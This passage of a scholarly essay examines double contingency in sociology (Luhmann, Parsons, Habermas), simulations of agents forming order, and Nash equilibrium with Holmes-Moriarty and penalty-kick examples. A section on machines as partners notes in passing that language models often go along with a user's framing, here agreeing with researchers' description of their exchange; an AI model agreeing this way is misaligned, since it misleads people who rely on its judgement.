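Luhmann also concluded, more radically, that social systems consist of communications and that human beings belong to the environment of those systems. Readers who find this hard to accept can still use the definition, since the bench example doesn't depend on the larger claim.

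### What Luhmann's account leaves open

Tutić's *Doppelte Kontingenz* (2016) separates two problems. Ego and alter can't find a fixed point from which to predict each other, and a theorist watching them can't predict what they will do. Luhmann dealt mainly with the first problem and offered only general hints for the second. Moves that come quickly and are easy to follow up have an advantage, so the status quo often persists. On the path, left and right are equally quick and easy to follow up, so these hints don't help the theorist predict which side ego and alter will choose.

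Luhmann also did not say how long the process takes, because that depends on how each party reacts, which he left unspecified. Suppose two walkers who have blocked each other both choose a side at random and try again. They pass with probability 1/2 on each try, so they need two tries on average, and the chance that they fail five times in a row is 1/32. If both always switch sides after a collision, they never pass. Luhmann's description fits both pairs equally well, since the walkers in each pair respond to each other's moves and accumulate a history. In practice, one of the second pair would probably notice the pattern and stand still. But then they would pass because the two walkers behaved differently, and Luhmann's account does not explain how such a difference arises.

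It is also hard to say what would count as failure. Vanderstraeten writes that every step after the first gesture reduces contingency, whether its effect is positive or negative. Two neighbours who have the same row about the hedge every time they meet therefore have a predictable order. This is a reasonable description, since feuds do have rules. But if feuds count as order, and so do two strangers silently agreeing to ignore each other, almost nothing could show that order had failed to emerge.

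Luhmann described how people start interacting but not where they will end up. A list of Nash equilibria has the opposite gap, since it gives the possible end points but not how people reach them. Later researchers built computer models of his black boxes, partly to supply the rules he left out.

### Does Luhmann rely on culture after all?

Tutić argues that Luhmann's answer for real encounters is very close to Parsons's. When people already have expectations, they will most likely continue what they take to be going on, and they judge this by what they expect of each other. Luhmann developed his concept of a norm in this context, as an expectation that people hold on to when someone disappoints it.

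The bench example supports Tutić. A gesture carries information only for someone who already has a view about what such gestures go with. Ego could take the sigh as a comment on the train only because he already knew what sighing at a station clock usually means. The shoulder calculation has the same weakness. If ego thought that people dip their left shoulder as often before going right as before going left, the dip would leave q at 1/2.

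The standard defence treats the pure case as only a limiting case, since Luhmann himself admits that it never occurs. Tutić himself reads Luhmann this way and quotes another sociologist, Schneider, who holds that even strangers meeting for the first time assume a minimum of expectations about each other's expectations. Kärtner calls the pure case a zero point from which a theorist can start to describe how expectations build up.

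This defence works, but the claim that a first move could produce order from nothing is still a thought experiment, because nobody has ever seen it happen. Luhmann accepted this, and in Vanderstraeten's account, research into the very origins of social order was no longer relevant to him.

Luhmann's account still differs from Parsons's because it requires only that ego and alter each bring some expectations, not that they bring the same ones. On Parsons's account, conscientious walkers from towns with opposite rules would keep colliding. Luhmann's account lets them respond to the first collision. One may step aside the next time, the other may notice, and they then have the beginnings of a rule that neither town taught them.

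### Reaching agreement by giving reasons

Habermas changed the problem by treating ego as a speaker who makes alter an offer without knowing whether alter will accept it. In Strydom's reconstruction of his solution, people who speak seriously always claim that a statement is true, a demand is legitimate, or a feeling is sincere. The hearer can challenge the claim, and the speaker commits to backing it with reasons if asked. When alter accepts the claim, both can act on it.

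Suppose ego calls out, "Keep to your left, there's ice on the other side." Alter can reply that there is no ice, that ego has no business giving orders, or that ego just wants the dry side for himself. If alter has no such objection, they pass each other, and both know why.

Habermas also gave culture a more modest role than Parsons did. In his account, culture supplies both the background that speakers take for granted and much of what they say, which they can criticize. Ego and alter can therefore argue about a norm that, for Parsons, they would have absorbed as children.

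This account locates failure better than Luhmann's does, because coordination breaks down at the point where alter says no and ego can't give a convincing reason. But it assumes a common language and two people who would rather persuade each other than bluff. It also doesn't explain how reasons could settle the simplest case. On a dry path with two equally good sides, every argument for keeping left is an equally good argument for keeping right. Ego and alter can agree that they need a rule and that either rule would do, but they still have to pick one. If ego then says "left, then?" and alter nods, the proposal has succeeded because it came first, which is Luhmann's mechanism working inside a conversation.

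### Adding an observer

Strydom thinks Habermas overlooked the importance of a third position in conversation besides speaker and hearer, that of an observer. He calls the resulting situation *triple contingency*. A and B deal with each other as before, but C, the observing public, has the power to define what they are doing, so whatever they say has to make sense to C. According to Strydom, Habermas noticed this position in his own analysis but mostly treated it as an ideal moral standpoint, whereas Strydom means an actual public that works out its view as the argument goes on.

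His examples are South Africa under apartheid and Northern Ireland before the Good Friday Agreement of 1998. He writes that the judgement of international observers and a wider watching public proved decisive in both. Sanctions, armed stalemate and changes of leadership also mattered, so the examples illustrate the idea but do not establish how much the public contributed.

A public makes it easier for ego and alter to predict each other only to the extent that they can predict the public. If both know that bystanders think people should keep left, each can expect the other to keep left to avoid embarrassment. If the bystanders are still arguing about it, ego also has to guess what they will decide and what alter thinks they will decide. Strydom is therefore right to describe a *higher* degree of contingency.

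### Can a machine be an alter?

Parsons did not count food as an alter because food has no expectations of ego. Luhmann's definition of communication leaves out what the participants think, which raises the question of whether a machine could take part in communication.

Esposito, a sociologist who works with Luhmann's theory, argued in 2017 that algorithms had become useful by reproducing communication instead of intelligence. In her examples, people get information from a watch without wondering what the watch meant. When a robotic toy reacts to a child, however, the child reads meaning into the reaction, so the unpredictability the child meets is in effect their own. Esposito called this *virtual contingency*.

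A search engine goes further. Google's original method, PageRank, ignored a page's content and ranked it by the pages that linked to it, giving more weight to links from highly ranked pages. A searcher therefore gets an answer shaped by the choices of many other people, and nobody had that answer in mind before the search. Esposito calls this "virtual double contingency". She concluded that the algorithm is not an alter ego and left open whether to call the exchange communication.

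PageRank is circular in much the same way as ego's and alter's choices, since each page's rank depends on the ranks of other pages. A computer can break this circle by starting with arbitrary ranks and recalculating until they settle, and the final ranks are the same whatever the starting values. On the path, however, the first move affects the outcome, since a chance first step to the left leads to a different rule than one to the right.

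By Parsons's test, Esposito is right about PageRank, which ranked pages and expected nothing of the person searching. Her claim that AlphaGo chose its moves without making predictions is weaker. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned from human games which moves people tend to play, and it searched through its opponent's likely replies. Her article gives the odds of Lee's famous move 78, in the one game he won, as 1 in 10,000, which was AlphaGo's own estimate of how likely a human was to play there. So AlphaGo did have expectations of its opponent in the sense of forecasts. It had none in Parsons's other sense, demands, since it didn't hold Lee to any standard or react to him with approval or disapproval.

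Roth and Lien (2026), in *When Programmes Disagree About Programmes*, asked two language models, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 and Google's Gemini 3, to interpret poems written in computer code. One poem, "Unhandled Love" by Daniel Bezerra, is a tiny program that defines something called "love" and throws it as an error that nothing in the program can handle, so the program crashes. The two models' first readings were similar, and both treated the crash as an image of overwhelming emotion. Roth and Lien then showed each model the other's interpretations, and finally passed the models' replies back and forth word for word.

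The models did not converge. Gemini's output now included the line "the poetry isn't in the execution; it's in the crash", while ChatGPT's reply was "the program does not choose death; it is incapable of survival". Each model's text began to label the other as a romantic or a cold logician, and later replies addressed the objections such an opponent would raise. Roth and Lien suggest that these roles made the disagreement manageable by making each side's next reply easier to anticipate. Luhmann would have recognized this as order without consensus.

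When the researchers described the exchange as double contingency, both models agreed. Roth and Lien rightly give this no weight as evidence, since language models often go along with a user's framing. They present the exchange as an illustration rather than a test. They didn't repeat it or control the models' settings, and they chose which replies to pass on and helped reinforce the roles.

These models come closer to being alters than PageRank does, because each one's replies seemed to depend on what the other would say next. But arguments between romantics and formalists are common in human writing, and a model could continue one without expecting anything of this particular opponent. The models also had nothing at stake, whereas Parsons's ego gains or loses by what alter does. Roth and Lien's other example has real stakes, because one company's program scores people's credit and other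 companies' programs may adjust in anticipation of the scores.

A simple experiment could separate expectation from imitation. Before passing on each reply, the researchers could ask the receiving model to predict it, then check whether the model predicts this opponent better than an unfamiliar one.

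## Simulations of agents with expectations about expectations

Luhmann left open how ego and alter react to each other, but a simulation must specify it. Researchers who simulated double contingency had to decide what an agent remembers, how it works out what the other agent expects of it, and how it chooses. They also had to define order precisely enough to tell when a simulation failed to produce it.

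### Two agents holding up signs

*On the Scalability of Social Order* (Dittrich, Kron and Banzhaf, 2003) simulates two agents, each with a sign that can show any whole number from 1 to N. They take turns, each reading the other's sign and then choosing a number for its own. The numbers have no meaning, and the agents have no norms or payoffs.

Each agent keeps two tables of probabilities. Its *ego-memory* records how it has answered each number, and its *alter-memory* records how the other agent has answered each number. All answers start out equally likely, and older entries lose weight over time.

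Two motives determine the choice. An agent wants to do what the other expects of it, and it estimates this from its ego-memory, on the assumption that the other has watched it and expects more of the same. It also wants to be able to forecast the other's answer. To measure how well it can do so, it takes the probabilities p₁ to p_N of the possible answers from its alter-memory and calculates

certainty = 1 + Σ pⱼ log_N pⱼ

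The certainty is 0 if all answers are equally likely and 1 if one answer is sure. A number's weight is (1 − α) times how much the other seems to expect it, plus α times the certainty, plus a small constant that keeps every number possible. The agent picks each number with a probability proportional to its weight raised to the power γ. At γ = 0 all numbers are equally likely, and the higher γ is, the more often the agent picks the number with the highest weight.

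Dittrich and colleagues work through an example with α = 0.5 and γ = 2, in which both signs start at 1. Agent A has no history, so it picks at random and happens to show 1 again. In A's ego-memory, the entry for answering 1 with 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Both entries in that row then gain 0.005, which is how the model represents forgetting, and dividing by their sum gives 0.545 for 1 and 0.455 for 2. B makes the same change in its alter-memory. B can now forecast A's answer to a 1 slightly better than A's answer to a 2, so it shows 1 with a probability of about 51%. B does show 1, and on the next turn A's own habit counts too, so A shows 1 with a probability of about 59%, and a chance choice has started to become a rule, much as Luhmann described.

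But these expectations of expectations are thin, because an agent simply treats a record of its own conduct as the other's expectation. At α = 0, an agent tends to repeat itself and would develop habits even if its partner picked numbers at random. The program also rules out the deadlock in which each party waits for the other, since the agents take turns and both signs have a number on them from the start.

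For two agents, Dittrich and colleagues measured order by how many different numbers appear in 50 steps and how certain the agents are when they choose. Neither measure depends on whether the agents do well. Suppose 1 means left and 2 means right, and A has learned always to show left while B always shows right. They would score as almost perfectly ordered, although two people walking towards each other who behaved like this would block each other every time.

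By these measures, two agents reached order over a wide range of settings. In one run with 64 numbers, α = 0 and γ = 1.5, they tried many numbers at first, but after about 400 steps each used only four. At step 1950, B made an unusual move. A had no habit for answering it and reacted almost at random, so B had no habit for responding to A's answer either. The disorder lasted until about step 2200, when they settled on a new pattern with five numbers each.

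Randomness in choice mattered most. With γ = 1, α = 0.5 and 300 available numbers, the agents used about 29 different numbers in 50 steps, compared with about 46 if they had picked at random. With γ = 1.5 they used far fewer, and making more numbers available made no difference.

### From two agents to a crowd

Dittrich and colleagues then put many agents together. At each step the program picks an ego and an alter at random, and only ego reacts. To measure order among the agents, they imagined an outsider who has inspected every agent's memory and has to guess how a randomly chosen, anonymous agent will answer a given number. A score of 0 means the outsider does no better than chance, and 1 means every guess is right.

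As the number of agents grew, the order disappeared. In a crowd, alter has probably never met this particular ego, so ego can't infer from its past what alter expects. In one run with 20 agents who cared only about certainty (α = 1), each agent stuck to one number whatever it saw. Every agent was completely sure what to do, but the numbers differed between agents, and the outsider's score was 0.39.

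In the next simulations, ego consulted its alter-memory instead, so it assumed that alter expected it to react as other agents had reacted to ego. With α = 0, groups of fewer than about ten agents now converged on common reactions. One group of ten ended up using only the numbers 1, 5 and 6, and all its members responded to each number in the same way. Larger groups still failed to converge, because each agent had seen answers only to numbers it had shown to others.

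Finally, Dittrich and colleagues let three randomly chosen agents watch each exchange and store ego's reaction in their alter-memories. Order now reached its maximum in crowds of every size they tried, but only at α = 0. At α = 0.5 and α = 1 it still broke down as the crowd grew. They cautioned that this last finding might not hold for other kinds of memory.

Unlike the public in Strydom's triple contingency, the observers in the program copy what they see without judging it. The copying works because each agent uses what others do as a guide to what they expect of it. Garfinkel's ticktacktoe players also assumed that the same rules applied to everyone, but they brought that assumption to the game, whereas the programmers wrote it into every agent.

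In a real population, people don't meet everyone equally often. Kron, Schimank and Lasarczyk (2003), in *Double Contingency and the Relevance of Networks for Communication Systems*, therefore simulated how the pattern of relations between actors affects the growth of order, and how disturbances affect it. Lasarczyk and Kron (2005), in *Coordination in Scaling Actor Constellations*, argued for small-world networks, in which most contacts are local but a few long-distance ones connect everyone in a small number of steps.

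### Agents with dispositions

Barber, Blanchard and colleagues, in *Expectation-driven interaction* (2006), gave each agent a third memory, the *response disposition*. This table holds the agent's general tendencies to answer one message with another. The agent brings it to every partner, and it stays fixed during the simulations. When an agent receives message s, its probability of replying with r is proportional to

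c₁ Q(r | s) + c₂ E(r | s) + c₃ H(r) + c₄ / n

Here Q is the disposition, E is the ego-memory, and n is the number of messages. The agent uses its alter-memory to calculate H(r), the uncertainty of the partner's answer to r, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program sets a negative sum to zero. Agents seek out surprising answers if c₃ is positive and avoid them if it is negative. Dittrich's rule with γ = 1 is the special case in which c₁ = 0, c₂ = 1 − α and c₃ = −α, with a suitable c₄.

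In one set of simulations there were 11 messages. A's disposition covered messages 1 to 7 and B's covered 5 to 11, so they had three in common. Each pair went through 128,000 exchanges of 11 messages, with c₄ = 0.01 throughout:

| What dominated the choice | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Disposition (c₁ = 0.99) | The pair mostly used the messages both knew |
| Own past replies (c₂ = 0.99) | Many different long-lasting patterns, with the most variation between runs |
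| Seeking uncertainty (c₃ = 0.99) | Replies became as unpredictable as possible |
| Avoiding uncertainty (c₃ = −0.99, with c₁ and c₂ at 0.99) | Blocks like those in the dispositions, but shifted to other messages |

Barber and colleagues also paired agents with random dispositions and varied the weights. The unpredictability of the exchanges changed abruptly near the point where c₃ changes sign. Luhmann had assumed that ego and alter find an open situation unbearable and want to settle something. In this model, his assumption corresponds to a negative c₃, and agents with a positive c₃ keep the situation open.

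Seeking uncertainty can help an agent learn, however. Barber and colleagues paired a "teacher", whose replies followed a fixed disposition, with a "student" that began with a random one, and measured how quickly the student's alter-memory came to match the teacher's behaviour. Students that avoided uncertainty generally reached a rough match sooner (a distance of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the fastest to reach a closer match (0.05) were students that sought it. This is probably because an agent that prefers predictable answers stops sending the messages it knows least about. More generally, an agent's picture of its partner is biased because the agent chooses which messages to send. For example, a walker who always keeps left doesn't learn what alter does when someone keeps right.

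Such pairs may not always settle down. Barber and colleagues assumed that they do, but had no proof. If c₃ is zero or positive and c₄ is positive, they expected the pair to reach the same final state however it started. The first move would then matter only for a while, though possibly for longer than any real conversation. For Luhmann, by contrast, the order consists of the history that ego and alter have built up. If c₃ is negative, there may be several final states or none. If there are several, early accidents could matter permanently.

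### An equation with the future in it

Leydesdorff (2008), in *The Communication of Meaning in Anticipatory Systems*, used a single equation for double contingency instead of a pair of agents:

xₜ = a xₜ₊₁ (1 − xₜ₊₁)

He took xₜ as ego's present state, xₜ₊₁ as the state that ego expects to be in next, and 1 − xₜ₊₁ as the next state that ego expects of alter. The equation comes from a standard model of population growth, in which the next value depends on the present one. Leydesdorff, following the mathematician Daniel Dubois, reversed the direction of time. Solving for the next value gives

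xₜ₊₁ = ½ ± ½ √(1 − 4xₜ / a)

With a = 4 and x starting at 0.5, the root is √0.5 ≈ 0.707, so the next value is either 0.854 or 0.146. The equation doesn't determine which. Leydesdorff drew a random number at each step, and one of his runs went 0.5, 0.146, 0.962, 0.598, 0.183. After ten steps there are 1,024 possible paths. Always taking the plus sign leads to 0.75, and always taking the minus sign leads to 0. If a is below 4, the calculation can also stop because the number under the root becomes negative. With a = 1.2 and a start at 0.2, this happened after his run went to 0.211 and 0.772.

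The equation does bring out one feature of double contingency. If the present depends on an expected future, several futures can fit the same present, and something else has to select one. Similarly, the walkers can pass each other if both keep left or if both keep right. But Leydesdorff's simulation selects a future with a random number, so it doesn't explain how people select one.

The meaning of x is also unclear. If x is the probability that ego keeps left, alter's probability of keeping left is 1 − x. So if ego is sure to keep left, alter is sure to keep right, and they can never agree on a side. Leydesdorff avoids this by defining alter only as whatever ego expects of what is not ego. But then alter has no memory or choices, and the equation describes only one mind.

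The link between the concept and the mathematics is loose as well. Leydesdorff's 2007 note *Modelling "Triple Contingency"* used a different equation for double contingency, xₜ = a(1 − xₜ₊₁)². A year later he used that form for *interaction*, the stage at which ego's and alter's expectations meet. Its values swing around 1 and can reach 2, so x can't be a probability there, and 1 − x is sometimes negative.

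Leydesdorff (2009), in *The Communication of Meaning and the Structuration of Expectations*, acknowledged that such mechanisms "can only be modeled and simulated, but not measured". He instead measured their supposed effect on texts, using a statistic that is negative when three patterns in the data together reduce uncertainty. For 102 articles from the journal *Social Networks*, he got +48 thousandths of a bit for author names, −57 for title words and −128 for both combined. These results suggest that the field's vocabulary is organized, which is plausible. But the calculation doesn't use x or a, so no result could have been evidence against the equation.

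### What the programmers put in

Only the models with agents can support a claim about how order arises, and they show that it can arise without shared norms. The agents in the 2003 model have no rule for which number should follow which. The pair whose pattern broke down at step 1950 later settled on a different one, so the particular pattern came from their history.

Both agents had everything else in common from the beginning. They had the same list of numbers, never misread a sign, took turns, and learned, forgot and chose in exactly the same way. Parsons required ego and alter to share symbols before they could share norms, and here the programmers supplied the symbols. Barber and colleagues let their agents differ, but did so by giving them dispositions, which represent what an agent brings from earlier experience. When the student agent ignored its disposition, its rate of learning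 the teacher's behaviour fell to zero.

A defender of Luhmann could fairly reply that a habit of repeating oneself or copying others is psychology, and that people have such habits without agreeing on anything. But the explanation would then depend on what the two parties are like. Dittrich and colleagues drew this conclusion themselves, arguing that Luhmann could do without a rule of choice once a social system exists, but not when explaining how one begins. These simulations don't show how much depends on the agents having the *same* rule, and it would be useful to test a pair that learn in quite different ways. Game theorists have studied learning rules much more systematically.

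Recent simulations often use language models as agents. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) lists studies of such agents forming a Hobbesian contract, norms and institutions, and the program-to-program exchange in *When Programmes Disagree About Programmes* applies the idea of double contingency directly. Unlike agents that only have numbered signs, these agents can talk, refuse and explain themselves, but it is harder to tell why anything happened. *Too Human to Model* (2025) argues that the causal link between what the agents do and what the group does becomes unclear, whereas agents in older simulations follow explicit rules. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) adds that a pattern doesn't reveal which rule produced it, and proposes changing a candidate rule and checking whether the effect holds across models and wordings. Dittrich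 and colleagues could run a similar test just by adding or removing observers.

Language models also learn a language and many norms from human writing before they interact with each other. That makes them more like Parsons's actors than Luhmann's black boxes. If a group of them comes to follow a norm, this may show how they apply existing culture to a new case, but not whether order can arise without that culture.

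## Nash equilibrium as an answer to mutual prediction

The simulated agents followed rules that their programmers had chosen. Game theorists start from payoffs instead, and ask what two parties would do if each did the best it could against the other. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had worked on this problem since 1928, when he used an episode from a Sherlock Holmes story in a book on economic forecasting. Holmes boards a train from London to Dover, where he can cross to the Continent and escape his enemy, Professor Moriarty. As the train pulls out, he sees Moriarty on the platform and expects him to hire a special train and follow. Holmes's train stops at Canterbury on the way. If both men get out at the same station, Moriarty will kill Holmes.

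If Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, he will go there too. If Holmes works this out, he will get out at Canterbury. If Moriarty works that out as well, he will stop at Canterbury, so Holmes should stay on to Dover, and they are back where they started. Whichever station Holmes chooses by this reasoning, Moriarty can reason the same way and wait for him there. Morgenstern concluded in 1935 that only an arbitrary decision, never knowledge, could break this chain.

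The walkers on the path have a different difficulty. If alter expects ego to keep left, alter keeps left, so ego keeps left too, and further reasoning never changes the answer. The same holds if they start from right. Any definite guess the walkers share is consistent, whereas in the chase none is.

### Holmes's odds

John von Neumann and Morgenstern solved the chase in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They gave Moriarty 100 for catching Holmes and −50 if Holmes gets away to the Continent. If Holmes gets out at Canterbury while Moriarty rushes on to Dover, the chase continues, and they counted that as 0. These are Moriarty's payoffs:

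| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets out at Canterbury |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Holmes's payoffs are the same numbers with the signs reversed, which makes this a *zero-sum game*: whatever one player gains, the other loses.

Let p be the probability that Moriarty goes to Dover and q the probability that Holmes does. Moriarty earns 100q on average at Dover and 100 − 150q at Canterbury, and these are equal when q is 2/5. Holmes loses 150p − 50 on average by going to Dover and 100 − 100p by getting out at Canterbury, and these are equal when p is 3/5. With any other odds, one man would have a single best station, the other could predict it, and the chain of predictions would start again. So in the only equilibrium, Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 3/5 and Holmes with probability 2/5.

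Holmes and Moriarty meet with probability 3/5 × 2/5 + 2/5 × 3/5 = 12/25, or 48%. Holmes reaches the Continent 16% of the time, and the chase goes on the other 36%. In Conan Doyle's story, Holmes gets out at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train go past. Von Neumann and Morgenstern noted that Doyle had each man make his more probable choice with certainty instead of 60% of the time, though the odds favour Moriarty. The exact odds depend on their made-up payoffs. If Holmes valued a continued chase as highly as an escape, each man would toss a fair coin and Holmes would die half the time.

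This solution replaces the endless chain of guesses and responses with a *fixed point*, a value that a procedure returns unchanged. Von Neumann and Morgenstern looked for a pair of probabilities that both men could know without either wanting to change his own. Holmes could tell Moriarty his odds, as long as he hid how the die had fallen, because Moriarty would average 40 at either station. Moriarty thinks that Holmes goes to Dover two times in five, Holmes knows that Moriarty thinks so, and all further expectations about expectations agree with these. Neither man gains by thinking further, though each can predict only the other's odds and not which station he will choose.

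### What Nash proved

Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-person zero-sum game has a solution of this kind. John Nash extended the result in a theorem published in 1950, which states that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many actions, has at least one equilibrium, perhaps in mixed strategies, whatever the payoffs. According to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, the Nobel seminar by Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), he got this result within fourteen months of starting graduate study at Princeton.

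In Nash (1951), *Non-Cooperative Games*, players act "without collaboration or communication". The proof that an equilibrium exists uses a function that takes any combination of mixed strategies, one for each player, and calculates a gain g for each action. The gain is how much more the action would earn than the player's present mixture, or 0 if it would earn less. The function then changes the action's probability from p to (p + g) / (1 + the sum of that player's gains). It leaves everything unchanged only when no action offers anyone a gain, which is exactly when the strategies form an equilibrium. By L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function from the set of all such combinations into itself must leave at least one of them unchanged, so an equilibrium exists.

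Brouwer's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but players who apply the function repeatedly need not reach it. Suppose that Holmes and Moriarty both begin by tossing a fair coin. Each would gain 12.5 by going to Dover instead, so the function raises each man's probability of going there to 13/13.5, or 96%. After the next step, Moriarty is almost certain to go to Dover and Holmes to get out at Canterbury. One step later Moriarty switches to Canterbury, then Holmes switches to Dover, and they are going round Morgenstern's circle again.

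The equilibrium is also fragile. If Moriarty goes to Dover three times in five, Holmes loses 40 on average whatever he does, so he gains nothing by sticking to his own equilibrium odds of two in five. The game theorist John Harsanyi called such equilibria "potentially unstable" for this reason. He proposed letting each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways only that player can see. Holmes may, for example, feel more seasick on some days than on others. He then has a definite best choice each day, but the choice looks random to Moriarty. On this view, a mixed strategy can describe one player's uncertainty about another who does not randomize.

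### Nash's two interpretations

Nash offered two possible interpretations of equilibrium in the last pages of his 1950 doctoral thesis. Kuhn and colleagues point out that neither appears in any of his other publications.

In one interpretation of equilibrium, Nash asked what a rational prediction of rational players' behaviour would be like. He assumed that it should be unique, that the players could deduce it and use it, and that knowing it would not lead them to act against it. Only an equilibrium can meet these requirements. If the prediction were that Holmes goes to Dover and Moriarty to Canterbury, Moriarty would deduce it and go to Dover. Nash called this "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation". The argument shows that a correct and publicly known prediction must be an equilibrium, but Nash assumed that exactly one such prediction exists.

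The other interpretation, which Nash called *mass-action*, doesn't require players to be clever or to know the whole game. It replaces each player with a large population whose members meet at random. People learn from experience which actions work best, and Nash assumed that the share of people using each action is stable. If people use only the actions that work best, those shares form an equilibrium. On the path, half of all walkers might always keep left and the other half always right. Someone meeting a stranger would then face the same odds as if every walker tossed a coin to choose a side.

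The economist Jörgen Weibull made this interpretation more precise at the 1994 seminar, showing that it depends on how people adapt. Suppose everyone walking uphill keeps left, everyone walking downhill keeps right, and people copy only others who are going the same way. Nobody sees an alternative, so they go on blocking each other. This pattern persists although it is not an equilibrium, but a few walkers trying the other side would be enough to upset it. If people sometimes try actions that nobody is using, and move toward those that do better than average, only an equilibrium can last. Weibull also showed that when people adapt by copying, if every action is in use at the start and the share of people using each action settles down, the shares settle at an equilibrium. These results concern populations that settle, as Nash assumed they do.

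### Was Parsons right about game theory?

In 1968, eighteen years after Nash's theorem, Parsons called the theory of games "perhaps the most sophisticated analysis" of double contingency. The praise is fair for the set-up of a game, where each player's payoff depends on everyone's choices. Tutić points out that this is a precise version of Parsons's definition. But Nash's definition of equilibrium refers only to what players do, not to the expectations about expectations that Parsons cared about.

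Parsons also claimed that game theory had proved that a complex system of self-interested people without rules is unstable, which is harder to defend. If "stable" means that nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone, Nash had proved that every finite game, however complex, has at least one stable combination of strategies.

However, Parsons added that he meant stable "in the above sense", and he had just described an order that keeps people's independence from becoming disruptive and increases the freedom of both the system and its members. This requires much more than an equilibrium, and the equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't provide it. The Princeton mathematician Albert Tucker invented this game for a talk to psychologists in 1950. Suppose that two traders can each deliver or cheat. They get 3 each if both deliver and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat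 gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each trader does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to cheat, although both would prefer that both deliver. Self-interest produces a bad order in this game, but not in every game. For example, two walkers who both keep left get the best result either could hope for.

Parsons has a stronger case with larger groups. Suppose three people, A, B and C, divide 90 coins by majority vote. If A and B agree to take 45 each, C can offer A 50 and keep 40. B can then offer C 45, and so on. Any division can be overturned, because two people can always find another that they both prefer. Von Neumann and Morgenstern analysed games with several players in terms of such coalitions, and they assumed that people honour agreements made outside the game, which is close to assuming a norm. Their solution, the *stable set*, doesn't exist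 for every game. Parsons may have had this in mind, since he wrote of a complex system, though he gave no reference. Nash instead treated the bargaining itself as a series of moves in a larger game and looked for its equilibria.

If "stable" means that behaviour returns to the same pattern after a disturbance, stability again depends on the game. Walkers go back to keeping left after one of them gets careless. In the chase, if Holmes goes to Dover slightly more often than two times in five, Moriarty should always go there, and the circle begins again. Parsons would have been right to say that a system without rules *need not* be stable.

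### Penalty kicks

Berger and Hammer (2007), in *Die doppelte Kontingenz von Elfmeterschüssen*, tested the mixed-strategy solution on football players and compared it with what Parsons and Luhmann offered. A penalty kick has the same structure as the chase. A well-hit ball reaches the goal in less than half a second, so the goalkeeper has to pick a side before seeing where it is going. He wants to match the kicker's choice, and the kicker wants to avoid his. Their companion working paper, *Links oder rechts; das ist hier die Frage* (2007), compares the penalty kick with police officers trying to surprise burglars. Berger and Hammer chose penalties because the same clearly defined decision can be observed many times.

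Their data cover all 1,043 penalties in the Bundesliga, the top German division, from the 1992/93 season to 2003/04. Right-footed kickers find it easier to shoot to their left and left-footed kickers to their right, and Berger and Hammer called this the natural side. For their main calculation they counted shots down the middle as natural, because kickers use the same technique for them, and left out the 17 cases in which the goalkeeper stayed in the middle. Their figures then give these scoring rates:

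| | Goalkeeper dives to natural side | Goalkeeper dives to other side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kicker shoots to natural side or middle | 64.4% | 87.9% |
| Kicker shoots to other side | 96.0% | 52.5% |

Let k be the probability that the goalkeeper dives to the natural side. The kicker does equally well with either choice if 64.4k + 87.9(1 − k) = 96.0k + 52.5(1 − k), which makes k about 0.528. Goalkeepers dived that way 52.8% of the time. The same calculation for kickers gives about 65%, but they chose the natural side or the middle only 58.4% of the time. The two players' choices were also statistically independent, as they should be when neither can see or guess what the other will do. The score, the half and home advantage made no detectable difference.

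Berger and Hammer concluded that goalkeepers behave almost optimally and that kickers could do slightly better by shooting to the natural side more often. But against goalkeepers who dive as these did, a kicker scores about 75.5% of the time with either choice, so the kickers lost nothing. In a mixed equilibrium, each player's odds make the other player indifferent between their options, so when kickers get their odds wrong, goalkeepers can exploit the error. These goalkeepers conceded 77.5% of penalties when they dived to the natural side and 73.1% when they dived to the other. They could therefore have gained by diving to the other side more often, although a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

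Other results were mixed. Kickers shot down the middle 14.5% of the time and goalkeepers stayed there only 1.6% of the time, a difference in the predicted direction. But shots down the middle went in only 67.5% of the time, against 75.5% and 78.2% for the two sides. In equilibrium, all three should succeed equally often. Some of the middle shots may have been aimed at a corner and missed it. Several other differences were in the predicted direction but small. For example, kickers chose the natural side 459 times and the other side 433 times, about what a fair coin would produce. Some predictions held only when Berger and Hammer counted middle shots as shots to the natural side.

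They also claimed that only game theory gave testable predictions. On Parsons's account, kicker and goalkeeper would have to share a pattern, but each would exploit any pattern the other followed. Before a shoot-out at the 2006 World Cup, coaches gave the German goalkeeper Jens Lehmann a note about where the Argentine players would shoot. Roberto Ayala shot in the predicted direction and Lehmann saved it, though Lehmann later said the writing was too smudged to read. If Ayala had known about the note, he could have shot the other way. Luhmann's solution also fails, because a kicker's gestures are likely to be feints and any visible first move would help the opponent.

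The claim is right about penalty kicks, but Berger and Hammer picked a game in which shared norms cannot help. They acknowledge that conventions settle which side of the road people drive on. Tutić, in his reply to them, argues that even an equilibrium presupposes shared knowledge much like Parsons's culture. Berger and Hammer also go too far in saying that Nash refuted Luhmann's view that people cannot calculate each other's behavior. Nash proved that consistent expectations exist, but not that two people can work them out.

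Berger and Hammer don't think that players calculate. They treat rationality as a useful "as if" assumption about totals, which fits the mass-action interpretation better than the rational-deduction one. The totals would look the same if some kickers always shot left and others always shot right. Experience may matter too, because the laboratory studies they review often found that people came closer to a mixed equilibrium after repeated play.

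Later work on German football largely agrees with Berger and Hammer. *Should I stay or should I go?* (2009) reanalysed their 1,043 kicks and three other datasets to answer a claim that goalkeepers dive too much because they feel worse about conceding a goal after standing still. It found that goalkeepers were close to the optimum, and that the contrary claim depended on treating kickers' behaviour as fixed. If goalkeepers stood still more often, kickers would shoot down the middle less. Dohmen and Sonnabend (2018), in *Further Field Evidence for Minimax Play*, considered only left and right and found equal expected payoffs for both, a cleaner result than Berger and Hammer's for kickers. They also could not reject the hypothesis that players choose at random, though this does not show that they do.

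### Defining, selecting and reaching an equilibrium

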